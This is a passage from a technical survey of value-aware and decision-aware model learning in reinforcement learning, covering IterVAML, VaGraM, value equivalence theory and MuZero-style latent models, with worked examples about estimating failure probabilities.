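The Wasserstein loss still has an advantage over maximum likelihood when the model's distribution barely overlaps the true one. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain that KL-type measures compare distributions point by point and become uninformative in this case, whereas a transport distance still measures how far apart they are. Model A, for example, has an infinite KL divergence from the truth but a Wasserstein distance of about 1.5 metres. A model with a small Wasserstein distance is nearly right about every smooth quantity,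 including those nobody had in mind during training. Training for a narrower class of quantities makes the model easier to fit, but the guarantee then covers fewer questions.

### Fitting the model to one value function at a time

A planner doesn't produce every function in a class. It produces a particular sequence of them, and Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, trains the model on that sequence. The method, IterVAML, builds on value iteration, which starts from a guess $V_0$ and repeatedly computes

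$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V_k(s')\Big].$$

Round $k$ uses the transition probabilities only to average $V_k$. Any model that gets this average right will do for that round, even if it's wrong about everything else. IterVAML therefore repeats these steps:

1. Collect transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ from the real system, and add them to the data.
2. Fit the model to the current value estimate $\hat V_k$, by minimising $\sum_i\big(\hat V_k(s_i')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V_k(s')\big)^2$.
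3. Fit the reward function by ordinary regression, if it is unknown.
4. Use the new model to compute a target $r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V_k(s')$ for each state and action in the data, and fit the next value estimate to these targets.
5. Switch to the policy that picks the best action under the new estimate.

Estimating the expectation in step 2 from a few model samples, instead of computing it exactly, biases the loss. This bias matters a good deal for MuZero-style training.

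IterVAML requires less of the model class than VAML does. In the earlier three-state example, action A leads to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each, but every model has to give states 1 and 3 the same probability. The model must predict (0.5, 0, 0.5) to get the chance of state 1 right, but (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) to get the chance of state 2 right. VAML has to compromise because it fits one model to both functions, while IterVAML fits one function at a time and can match each exactly.

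The drawback is that each model in the sequence only has to be accurate for one function. Suppose we use the method's policy-evaluation version to compute the probability of failure before a deadline. The first model only needs to give the right chance of failing on the next step. The second needs to give the right average of that one-step failure probability, and so on back from the deadline. If an engineer keeps the last model and uses it to estimate an earlier function, there is no guarantee that the estimate will be accurate.

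Farahmand's error-propagation theorem is about the final policy. Let $\Delta_K$ be the average amount of value lost by following the policy after $K$ rounds and not the best one. Let $e_k$ be the model's error in the expected value of $\hat V_k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ the regression error in step 4, both as root-mean-square averages over the data. Then

$$\Delta_K\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\bar C\max_{k<K}\big(\varepsilon_k+\gamma e_k\big)+2\gamma^K R_{\max}\Big].$$

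The last term is the remaining error from the starting guess, which shrinks with each round. The coefficient $\bar C$ measures how well the data covers the states and actions that *any* sequence of policies could reach, and it's infinite if some policy can reach a state and action that the data doesn't cover. Even with ideal coverage ($\bar C=1$), the factor in front is 19,800 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, so guaranteeing a loss below 1, on a scale of 0 to 100, requires errors in expected value below about 0.00005 in every round. The last term also takes more than 1,050 rounds to fall to 1.

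A second theorem bounds the model's error in one round. With high probability, the mean squared error in expected value is at most that of the best model in the class, plus a term that shrinks as $n^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, grows with the complexity of the class. A simple class gets a rate close to $1/n$, and a very rich one close to $1/\sqrt n$. So with enough data, IterVAML finds the most value-accurate model in the class, which maximum likelihood failed to do in the three-state example. The proof assumes that the class is convex, that each round has fresh independent data, and that the algorithm finds the minimum of the loss. Classes of neural networks are generally not convex, and training them may not find the minimum. Farahmand ran no experiments, and IterVAML was never widely used in practice, as *Calibrated Value-Aware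 Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) notes.

### Predictions where the value function means nothing

*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) explains why IterVAML can fail. Suppose the real next state has an estimated value of 5. IterVAML's loss is zero for any predicted state whose estimated value is also 5, even one that the system can never reach. The value network has not been trained on such states, so its output for them is arbitrary and matches only by coincidence. The next update to the value network may change that output completely, making the prediction badly wrong. Because the loss surface is so irregular, gradient descent may never correct it.

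They showed this on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. To isolate the effect of the loss, they took a sequence of value functions from a separate learner that used no model, and trained transition models on states spread evenly over the whole state space. Every 1,000 training steps, they switched to the next value function. A linear model stayed stable under the value-aware loss and had the lowest value error of the methods tested. A network with a single layer of 16 neurons fitted the first value function well, but diverged soon after the switch to the second. It had learned to predict states that a pendulum cannot reach.

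Their remedy, VaGraM (value-gradient weighted model loss), never evaluates the value function at a predicted state. It assumes that the model's prediction $f(s_i,a_i)$ is close to the observed next state $s_i'$, so that a straight-line approximation of $V$ around $s_i'$ is good enough. The value-aware loss then becomes

$$\sum_i\Big(\nabla V(s_i')\cdot\big(f(s_i,a_i)-s_i'\big)\Big)^2.$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ measures how sensitive the value is to each number in the state. This version has its own flaw, because errors can cancel. If the gradient is $(3,1)$, a prediction error of $(1,-3)$ costs nothing, and neither does an error a thousand times as large in the same direction, where the straight line is no longer any guide. VaGraM therefore penalises each number separately:

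$$\sum_i\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s_i')\Big)^2\big(f_j(s_i,a_i)-s_{i,j}'\big)^2.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum times the number of state dimensions is at least as large as the previous loss. In the example, the error $(1,-3)$ now gives a loss of $9+9=18$. The new loss is squared error with weights that vary from one transition to the next. If no weight is zero, its only minimum is at the observed state.

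The main tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. Voelcker and colleagues took an existing algorithm that trains its value function on transitions generated by the model, and replaced the model's maximum likelihood loss with VaGraM. With both losses, they also added real transitions to the value function's training data. The algorithm's usual model is a set of seven networks, each with four layers of 200 neurons. At that size, the algorithm earned a total reward of about 3,200 with either loss. With two layers of 64 neurons, it could not keep the robot upright even briefly when the model was trained with maximum likelihood, but its reward barely fell with VaGraM.

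They also added irrelevant numbers to the state whose erratic dynamics are hard to learn. With 5 of them, both methods did about as well as before. With 15, VaGraM got much more reward than maximum likelihood. With 20, neither could reliably keep the robot upright, because the value function, which supplies VaGraM's weights, no longer distinguished the relevant numbers from the irrelevant ones.

This is decent evidence that value-aware training helps when a model is too small for its task, but part of the gain came from replacing probabilistic models with the kind VaGraM's derivation uses, which makes single predictions. When Voelcker and colleagues trained small single-prediction models on plain squared error, those models also led to much higher reward than the probabilistic ones, but became unstable in longer training. VaGraM still beat them consistently.

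Results on other robots are weaker. A bug had spoiled these results in an earlier version of the paper. In the corrected runs, VaGraM matched maximum likelihood on two robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, but was unstable on a third, Ant, where the value gradients varied wildly between transitions. Normalising the value function fixed the instability on Ant but hurt performance on the other two. The method also required clipping the largest 5% of gradients, and training the value function on real data at first so that a bad model and a bad value function don't reinforce each other.

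Short imagined runs may also have helped. The Hopper algorithm starts each run from a real state, so errors in the neglected numbers have less time to build up than in Wang, Fan and Huang's gridworld, where weighting the loss led to worse decisions.

For a failure probability, the local approximation causes a more basic problem. The robot beside the cliff has zero risk of falling until the last centimetre before the edge. Suppose a real step ends 5 centimetres from the edge, where the risk and its gradient are both zero. If the model predicts that this step takes the robot over the edge, VaGraM's loss at that transition is zero, although the error in the failure probability is 100 percentage points. The original value-aware loss would have penalized this error. Voelcker and colleagues say that zero gradients were rare in practice, but their value functions described reward for hopping, which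 changes almost everywhere. They also found that adding a penalty for the curvature that the local approximation leaves out made performance worse.

### Skipping the value function

Some methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of those parameters raises expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

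A policy-gradient learner only needs its model to get the gradient right. In 2020 Abachi and colleagues proposed policy-aware model learning (PAML), which minimises the distance between the gradient computed from real runs and the gradient computed from the model's runs. Both gradients use the same estimate of $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. This estimate comes from real data.

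Wei and colleagues found that, on a linear control problem, PAML learned more slowly than maximum likelihood and ended up with less reward, but did much better once the state contained irrelevant numbers. On more complex simulated robots, the two performed about equally, with or without irrelevant numbers.

PAML's loss is also a very poor measure of how good or dangerous a policy is. If the policy is so good that no small change would improve its choice of action in any state, every state contributes zero to the gradient. This is true whatever states the model predicts, so every possible model has zero loss.

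Differentiable planning trains the model through the planner. The model's parameters $\theta$ determine the plan, which determines the actions and therefore the reward. If each step is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust $\theta$ directly to increase the reward. Amos and Yarats (2020) did this with a planner that repeatedly samples action sequences and concentrates on the better ones. Their method matched Dreamer, a well-known model-based learner, on two simulated robots with about a tenth as much experience in the environment.

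Differentiating through a long planning computation is expensive, and Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found a shortcut. Their method, optimal model design, plans until the value estimate $Q$ satisfies an optimality condition $g(\theta,Q)=0$ in the model. The implicit function theorem then gives the effect of the model on the finished plan without retracing the steps that led to it:

$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial Q}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}.$$

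The outer loss measures how well $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation on real transitions. Training the model this way beat maximum likelihood on cart-pole and one simulated robot when the model was small or the state contained distractions, the same conditions that favoured VaGraM.

Training a model for the final reward can also favor inaccurate predictions. If a planner looks too few steps ahead to detect a hazard, a model that places the hazard closer than it really is will lead to better decisions. But that model would give poor estimates of the probability of reaching the hazard.

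### Four ways to make a model decision-aware

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and sorted their methods into four categories.

| Category | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution correction | Gives more weight to the data that matter most, usually those closest to what the current policy does | Transition occupancy matching |
| Control as inference | Treats learning the model and choosing the policy as one problem of probabilistic inference | Variational model-based policy optimisation |
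| Value equivalence | Trains the model to predict values or policy gradients, not states | VAML, IterVAML, VaGraM, PAML |
| Differentiable planning | Trains the model through the planner | Amos and Yarats's planner, optimal model design |

Distribution correction still trains the model by maximum likelihood and only reweights the data. The model learns to predict whole states, so it doesn't depend on a value function as VAML does, but it may become less accurate for policies that behave differently. In one comparison that Wei and colleagues cite, transition occupancy matching did significantly better than VaGraM in all but one environment, so predicting values isn't clearly the best way to get good decisions.

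Control as inference deserves more caution. It asks which actions and transitions would be likely *given* that things turn out well. In the 2020 method of Chow and colleagues, variational model-based policy optimisation, the ideal model is therefore

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\propto P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')},$$

which deliberately exaggerates the chance of good outcomes. If the ditch at the junction has a true probability of 1% and a value 3 units below that of either lane, this model gives it a probability of 0.05%. The optimism can speed up learning, but it makes the model's own estimate of risk 20 times too low.

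Wei and colleagues also place some deliberately pessimistic methods in the value-equivalence category. One of these, RAMBO, learns from a fixed dataset. It fits the model to the data by maximum likelihood while lowering the values that the current policy achieves in the model. The likelihood term dominates where data are plentiful, and elsewhere the model is pessimistic. Pessimistic errors are safer than optimistic ones, but only if the reward accounts for the harm in question. If a robot's reward measures only walking speed, for example, the model may underestimate the robot's speed and also underestimate how often it hits someone.

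## Which models count as value equivalent?

Many models can have a value-aware loss of exactly zero. Training may end at any of them, so we can infer from a zero loss only what they all have in common. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues asked which models belong to this group, leaving training aside.

Their definition needs a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal V$ of functions that give each state a number. A model here consists of learned rewards as well as learned transition probabilities, so it has its own Bellman operator $\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi$ for each policy. It is value equivalent to the real environment, with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$, if

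$$\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

The functions don't have to be value functions. A planner that only applies these policies' Bellman operators to these functions gets the same results from the model as from the environment.

### An example with one free number

Suppose a machine that has just started up moves to one of three states: nominal, degraded or failed. Under the current policy, it never fails from the nominal state and fails half the time from the degraded state, so the eventual-failure probabilities are $V=(0,\,0.5,\,1)$. The true probabilities of moving to these states are $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.2)$. The machine's eventual-failure probability at start-up is therefore $0.5\times0.2+1\times0.2=0.3$.

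A model is value equivalent for this policy and this function if it also gives an average of 0.3. Taking $2t$ of probability away from the degraded state and giving $t$ each to the nominal and failed states doesn't change the average, so every row of the form

$$(0.6+t,\;\;0.2-2t,\;\;0.2+t)$$

will do, as long as no probability becomes negative. That allows any $t$ from −0.2 to 0.1.

| $t$ | Nominal | Degraded | Failed | Expected $V$ |
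|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 (truth) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In one of these models the machine never fails immediately, and in another it fails immediately 30% of the time. With enough data, maximum likelihood would give $t=0$. The value-aware loss is zero for every model on the line, so the final $t$ depends on where training started and on the optimiser.

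### What each extra requirement removes

Adding a policy to $\Pi$ or a function to $\mathcal V$ adds equations that the model has to satisfy, so the set of equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. It stays the same if the new function is a linear combination of functions already in the set, because expectations are linear:

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[\alpha v(s')+\beta w(s')\big]=\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\,v(s')+\beta\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\,w(s').$$

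A model that averages $v$ and $w$ correctly must therefore average $\alpha v+\beta w$ correctly. Every model averages constant functions correctly, because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. In the start-up example, a model with the right average of $V$ also has the right average of $1-V$, the probability of never failing. Requiring the right average of a second function that isn't of the form $a+bV$, such as one that is 1 in the failed state and 0 elsewhere, would force $t=0$.

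The result can fail if the model also learns its rewards. A Bellman update adds the reward to the expected next value, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Suppose a model of the machine wrongly adds a cost of 0.1 at start-up, but predicts $(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ for the next state, which lowers the expected $V$ to 0.2. The total is still 0.3, so the update of $V$ is right. The update of $2V$ should give 0.6, but the model gives $0.1+0.4=0.5$. The proof in the 2020 paper doesn't address this problem. The result holds for every linear combination if the model's rewards are right, and otherwise for combinations whose weights add up to 1.

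Policies combine in a similar way, except that the weights can differ from state to state. If a new policy mixes the actions of the old ones, its Bellman update in each state is the same mixture of their updates. Covering every policy therefore takes only one policy per action, which always chooses that action. The model may still give the wrong *value* for some policies, because a new policy's value function may lie outside the span of $\mathcal V$.

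Grimm and colleagues also worked out how quickly the set shrinks. Suppose there are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the rewards are right, and the requirements cover $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of which is redundant in the sense just described. The dimension of the set, meaning how many numbers we can still choose freely, is then at most

$$|S|\big(|S||A|-mk\big).$$

A transition model is a table with $|S||A|$ rows and $|S|$ columns, so it has $|S|^2|A|$ entries. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per state, so $m$ policies and $k$ functions give $mk|S|$ equations to subtract from that total. The set sizes multiply because each new function adds equations for every policy. At most $|A|$ policies can be non-redundant.

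The bound ignores the requirement that each row sum to 1. If no combination of the functions is constant, including those equations lowers it to $|S|\big((|S|-1)|A|-mk\big)$. One of the gridworlds in the 2020 paper has 68 states and 4 actions, so its transition table starts with $68\times67\times4=18{,}224$ free numbers. With four policies, one per action, each function removes 272 of them, and 67 functions leave none free. With a single policy, the same 67 functions leave 13,668 free, three quarters of the total. A single policy's Bellman operator depends only on the average over the actions the policy takes, so it can't determine what each action does separately.

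When the set of policies and the set of functions span all policies and all functions, only the true model is value equivalent. For a function that equals 1 in one state and 0 in all others, the expected value at the next step is the probability of moving to that state. A model that gets this right for every state and action therefore has every transition probability right. Its rewards must also be right, because the Bellman update of the function that is zero everywhere is just the expected reward. If the candidate models don't include the true model, none of them is value equivalent.

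### Choosing functions for a planner

Requiring equivalence on the full set of functions defeats the purpose, but a smaller set $\mathcal V$ can be enough for planning. One sufficient condition is that, for every policy, the Bellman update of any function in the span of $\mathcal V$ is also in that span. If planning starts from a function in the span, all its updates stay there, so a model that is value equivalent on $\mathcal V$ for every policy gives exactly the right optimal values.

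The three-state example from the comparison with maximum likelihood has this property, because any Bellman update gives states 2 and 3 equal values. Every function that gives those two states equal values is a combination of a constant and the function $(1,0,0)$, so matching that one function, with the right rewards, is enough.

A planner's limitations can also reduce what its model has to match. As in the linear case of VAML, a planner whose value functions are all weighted sums of a few features only needs a model that matches those features. Matching them doesn't help someone who later wants to predict a quantity the features can't represent.

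For their capacity-limited comparison with maximum likelihood, Grimm and colleagues chose the functions in two ways. They collected a million transitions by acting at random, and each policy in $\Pi$ always took the same action. Besides cart-pole, they used the 68-state gridworld, where the agent has to reach a corner, and Catch, where a paddle has to intercept a falling ball.

In some runs on the gridworld and Catch, the functions were the true values of randomly chosen policies, and in others they were the features of the planner's value function. The advantage over maximum likelihood generally held with either choice. Cart-pole was harder because neural networks represented the value functions, which left no small set of features to use. A fixed set of random networks had to be very large to work, so the cart-pole experiments used five new random networks at each training step.

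These are fair tests of the idea that a small model should use its capacity to represent values, but they relied on the true values of random policies, which a real learner couldn't compute without the true transition probabilities. The tests also judged each model by the reward its policy earned, which doesn't measure how accurately the model predicts the value of any other policy.

### Matching after many steps, or only in the long run

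Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, loosened the definition by comparing the results of $k$ Bellman updates. A model is order-$k$ value equivalent if

$$\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi^{\,k}v=\mathcal T_\pi^{\,k}v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V,$$

where $\mathcal T_\pi^{\,k}$ means applying the update $k$ times. The original definition is the case $k=1$. With a larger $k$, a model may be wrong about individual steps if its errors cancel by step $k$.

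They illustrate this with states arranged in a ring. With two states, each always leads to the other. Leaving the first gives a reward of 1, leaving the second gives none, and $\gamma=0.9$. A model in which the state never changes can give a reward of 0.526 per step in the first state and 0.474 in the second. Over two steps from the first state, the real system has a return of 1 and ends where it began. The model ends in the same state, with a return of $0.526+0.9\times0.526=1$. The two-step returns from the second state also agree, at 0.9, so the model is order-2 equivalent for *every* function, although it gets every transition wrong.

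If a model agrees with the environment after $k$ updates, it also agrees after $2k$, $3k$ and so on, provided that $\mathcal V$ contains the results of updating its own functions. Going from $k$ to a multiple of $k$ can therefore only enlarge the class. As $k$ goes to infinity, the updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting guess, so the choice of $\mathcal V$ no longer matters. The condition that remains is proper value equivalence:

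$$\hat V^{\pi}=V^{\pi}\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

Checking this condition takes one update, not infinitely many. A model satisfies it for $\pi$ exactly when one update in the model leaves the true value function unchanged, $\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi V^\pi=V^\pi$. If the model's value function $\hat V^\pi$ equals $V^\pi$, this is the model's Bellman equation. Conversely, if one update leaves $V^\pi$ unchanged, so does any number of updates. With $\gamma<1$, repeated updates in the model always converge to $\hat V^\pi$, so $V^\pi$ must equal $\hat V^\pi$.

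Without a discount, a model can pass the one-step check and still give the wrong probability of eventual failure. Suppose a model keeps the start-up machine in its start-up state forever. The expected eventual-failure probability at the next step is then 0.3, so the model passes. But the machine never fails in the model, so the failure probability computed from the model is 0. A discount removes the problem, and so does a deadline, because the model would then pass only if the machine's risk of failure were the same for every deadline. Anyone who fits a failure probability without either has to check separately that runs in the model end.

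Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, the proper class generally contains many models. Order-one equivalence for all policies and all functions requires each policy's updates to be correct on every function. Proper equivalence requires them to be correct only on that policy's own value function, and most functions of the state are not the value function of any policy.

Grimm and colleagues looked at what such models are like in a 104-state gridworld. They started from 120 random models and trained them towards equivalence of different orders, using 100,000 sampled policies. The trained models ended up further apart as the order rose, and furthest apart for proper equivalence. One of the proper models contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. Its errors had to balance out for the values to be right. (They interpret MuZero's training as approximately fitting a proper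 model for one policy, the one that is currently collecting the data.)

### Good enough for planning, but not for every policy

Any model that is properly equivalent for all policies still leads to an optimal policy. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal in the environment and $\hat\pi$ optimal in the model. Then, in every state,

$$V^{\hat\pi}=\hat V^{\hat\pi}\ge\hat V^{\pi^*}=V^{\pi^*}.$$

The two equalities hold because the model has the right values for both policies, and the inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. So $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ in the real environment.

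The argument only uses the values of two policies, and we can choose both to be deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in the same state. So a model is good enough for planning if it is right about all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues argue that, without further information, no smaller set of policies will do. Any deterministic policy we leave out might be the only optimal one, and the model could underestimate its value.

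A model that is right about every deterministic policy can still be badly wrong about policies that choose actions at random. The proof uses a three-state counterexample, but a simpler one is enough. In the real environment, a robot at a ledge can step forward and fall, or wait and stay where it is. In the model, waiting takes the robot to a safe place, where it remains forever.

| Policy at the ledge | True probability of eventually falling | Model's probability |
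|---|---|---|
| Always step forward | 100% | 100% |
| Always wait | 0% | 0% |
| Wait, but step forward 1% of the time | 100% | 1% |

The model evaluates both deterministic policies correctly, so planning with it leads to the right choice, which is to wait. But a robot that occasionally steps forward by mistake could do so at any time step, so it will eventually fall. In the model, it has only one chance to fall. The model's estimate is far too low even with discounting: with $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 for the step that causes the fall, the true score for this policy is about 0.50, but the model gives 0.01. Policies with some randomness are common in reinforcement learning because most learners need it to explore, so an evaluator can't assume that a model good enough for planning is also good enough to estimate the risk of these policies.

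Yet the deterministic version is more useful for a planner with a small model. Grimm and colleagues again forced all transitions through a limited number of intermediate groups, and fitted some models to deterministic policies and others to stochastic ones. As capacity fell, the models fitted to deterministic policies produced better plans. The deterministic requirement is weaker, so more models satisfy it and a small class is more likely to contain one.

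### Variables the values don't depend on

Suppose the delivery robot earns reward only for deliveries, and its state is $(x,y)$, where $y$ records whether the robot has broken a vase and $x$ is everything else. The vase doesn't affect how the robot moves, and the policies under consideration ignore it. The value of each of these policies therefore depends only on $x$.

Now build a model that has the right rewards and the right probabilities for the next $x$, but always predicts that the vase is intact. The expected value at the next state doesn't involve $y$, so it comes out right:

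$$\mathbb E_{(x',y')\sim\hat P}\,V^\pi(x')=\mathbb E_{(x',y')\sim P}\,V^\pi(x').$$

The model is properly equivalent for all of these policies, and so is a model in which the vase is always broken, or one in which it breaks and mends at random. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if the values of the policies in $\Pi$ don't depend on some variable, a properly equivalent model may give that variable any dynamics. Order-one equivalence for all functions would rule these models out, because "the vase is intact" is a function of the state.

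This freedom makes value-equivalent models attractive for planning, since the irrelevant variable might be a flickering background that would take a lot of capacity to predict. But it also means that an evaluator can't treat perfect value predictions as evidence that the model predicts the vase correctly.

The theorem's condition is stricter than "the reward ignores the vase", however. It has to hold for every policy in $\Pi$, and some policies react to things that earn no reward. For example, the value of a policy that stops all deliveries once the vase has broken depends on the vase, and a model in which the vase never breaks will overestimate that value. If $\Pi$ includes this policy, the model is no longer properly equivalent. So if $\Pi$ is large enough, a properly equivalent model must account for some variables that the reward ignores. But a planner has no reason to include such policies,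 because a robot rewarded only for deliveries can act optimally without looking at the vase.

### When the match is only approximate

A model fitted to data never achieves exact equality. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces it with a tolerance $\epsilon$. A model is approximately equivalent if, for every policy in $\Pi$ and function in $\mathcal V$, its $k$-step updates differ from the environment's by at most $\epsilon$ in every state. Several of the exact results then hold in a weaker form.

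If $\mathcal V$ contains the value functions of the policies in $\Pi$, the model's values for those policies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. For $k=1$, this bound is $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which follows from the simulation lemma when the average one-step error is replaced by the largest.

With $\gamma=0.99$ this is $100\epsilon$, so to know a discounted failure score to within 0.001, we would need one-step errors below 0.00001. A larger $k$ reduces the multiplier, to about 20 for $k=5$, but errors also build up over the $k$ steps. A one-step error of $\epsilon$ can grow to $\epsilon(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ after $k$ steps, and multiplying that by $1/(1-\gamma^k)$ gives $100\epsilon$ again.

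A policy planned in the model falls short of the best policy by at most twice the error in the model's values, for the same reason that choosing among imagined plans loses at most $2D$. This bound holds only if the values are accurate for every deterministic policy, or at least for the two being compared.

The result about linear combinations changes more. Grimm and colleagues require the weights $\alpha_i$ to add up to 1, which solves the reward problem, and let $c$ be an upper bound on the sum of their absolute values. An error of at most $\epsilon$ on each function then allows an error of up to $c\epsilon$ on the combination. For an ordinary weighted average, with no negative weights, $c=1$ and the bound stays at $\epsilon$. When the weights are large and have opposite signs, $c$ can be very large.

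For example, suppose we fit the start-up machine's next-state probabilities to the original $V=(0,\,0.5,\,1)$ and to $W=(0,\,0.49,\,1)$, the eventual-failure probabilities under a slightly better maintenance policy. An exact match on both would pin down the true row. But the function that is 1 only in the failed state equals $50W-49V$, which makes $c=99$. The row $(0.701,\,0,\,0.299)$ gives an expected $V$ of 0.299 instead of the true 0.300, and an expected $W$ of 0.299 instead of the true 0.298. Both errors are only 0.001, yet the probability of immediate failure is 0.299 instead of 0.2. In practice, an evaluator therefore needs to know how different the functions are from one another, as well as how many are independent.

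For a function that isn't a combination of the fitted ones, we can still use its distance from them to bound the error. If it differs from some function in $\mathcal V$ by at most $\beta$ in every state, then the real and model updates each shift by at most $\gamma^k\beta$, and the total error is at most $\epsilon+2\gamma^k\beta$. The bound is useful only when $\beta$ is small. The immediate-failure function differs from $V$ by 0.5 in the degraded state, so without discounting the bound is at least 1 and rules out nothing.

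Fitting more functions would widen the guarantee, but a small model may not be able to fit them all well. Grimm and colleagues found cases where a low-capacity agent earned more reward with a model that was accurate on a few functions than with one that was less accurate on many. Adding another safety quantity to the training loss can therefore make a small model worse at the quantities it already predicted well.

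## How do MuZero-style latent models learn, and does their training find the right model?

MuZero is the best-known system that trains a model only for values and decisions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) wanted a program that could plan as well as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier board-game program, without being given the rules. MuZero's latent model predicts learned internal states, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning.

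Two earlier systems led up to MuZero. The Predictron rolled an abstract model forward and trained it so that the rewards along the way added up to the right value, but it had no actions. Value Prediction Networks added actions and a simple lookahead search. MuZero also predicts a policy and uses a much stronger search.

### Three networks and a tree search

The representation network $h$, or encoder, turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and computes a reward and the next latent state. The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and estimates a policy and a value:

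$$z^0=h(o_1,\ldots,o_t),\qquad(\hat r^k,z^k)=g(z^{k-1},a^k),\qquad(\hat\pi^k,\hat v^k)=f(z^k).$$

MuZero has no decoder to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that many other world models include one.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search inside the model. Each simulation starts from the current latent state and follows a path of actions. The search favors actions that have high estimated values, that the policy network gives high probability, and that earlier simulations rarely tried. At the end of the path, $g$ computes one new latent state and $f$ estimates its value. The search uses this estimate to update the average values of the actions along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then samples its move from the search policy, which is based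 on the share of simulations that took each first action.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes the observations up to time $t$, and unrolls the model for $K=5$ steps along the actions that the player really took. The loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(r_{t+k},\hat r^k)+\ell^v(G_{t+k},\hat v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\hat\pi^k)\Big]+c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed one. The third compares the predicted policy with the search policy from that point in the game, and the last discourages large weights. The value target $G$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari it combines $n$ observed rewards with the search's own value estimate $\nu$ after them:

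$$G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}.$$

This loss trains all three networks together. None of its terms compares the latent state $z^k$ with anything in the environment, or even with the encoding of the observation that actually followed.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best Atari program on 42 of 57 games. In Go it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, even when both had 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. That's good evidence that the Go model is accurate in the positions that matter for strong play. The Atari scores are much weaker evidence about the model, because using more than about 100 simulations brought no gain and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when it just follows its policy network.

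### Later systems, with and without state prediction

In a game with rare rewards, MuZero's loss gives the dynamics network little to learn from until the value estimates are roughly right. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor by Ye and colleagues, therefore adds a consistency loss. This penalises the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the observation that really came next:

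$$\big\|z^m-\operatorname{sg}[h(o_1,\ldots,o_{t+m})]\big\|^2.$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the second encoding as fixed. Without this or some other safeguard, the encoder could make the loss zero by giving every observation the same latent state, a failure known as collapse. TD-MPC2, which Hansen and colleagues published in 2024 for continuous control, also combines a consistency loss with predictions of reward and value. It plans by sampling action sequences a few steps long and scoring them.

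A consistency loss brings back some state prediction, but only for the information the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards information about whether the delivery robot has broken a vase, the dynamics network can predict every encoding perfectly without representing anything about vases.

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, go the other way and drop state prediction altogether. Their October 2026 system learns from a fixed dataset how to bring a simulated robot to any given goal. The reward is −1 per step until the goal. If a recorded run passed through the goal $d$ steps after some state, the return from that state is therefore

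$$R=-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma},$$

or −39.5 for $d=50$ and $\gamma=0.99$. VPFlow unrolls its model over 16 recorded actions and trains the encoder, the dynamics and the value function together, so that the value of each predicted latent state matches this number.

On 17 datasets where the system reads the robot's state directly, VPFlow reached the goal in 63.2% of trials, compared with 32.9% for the best standard method without a model. On 13 datasets of camera images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%, though in one very large maze VPFlow succeeded in 10% of trials and a competing method in 47%.

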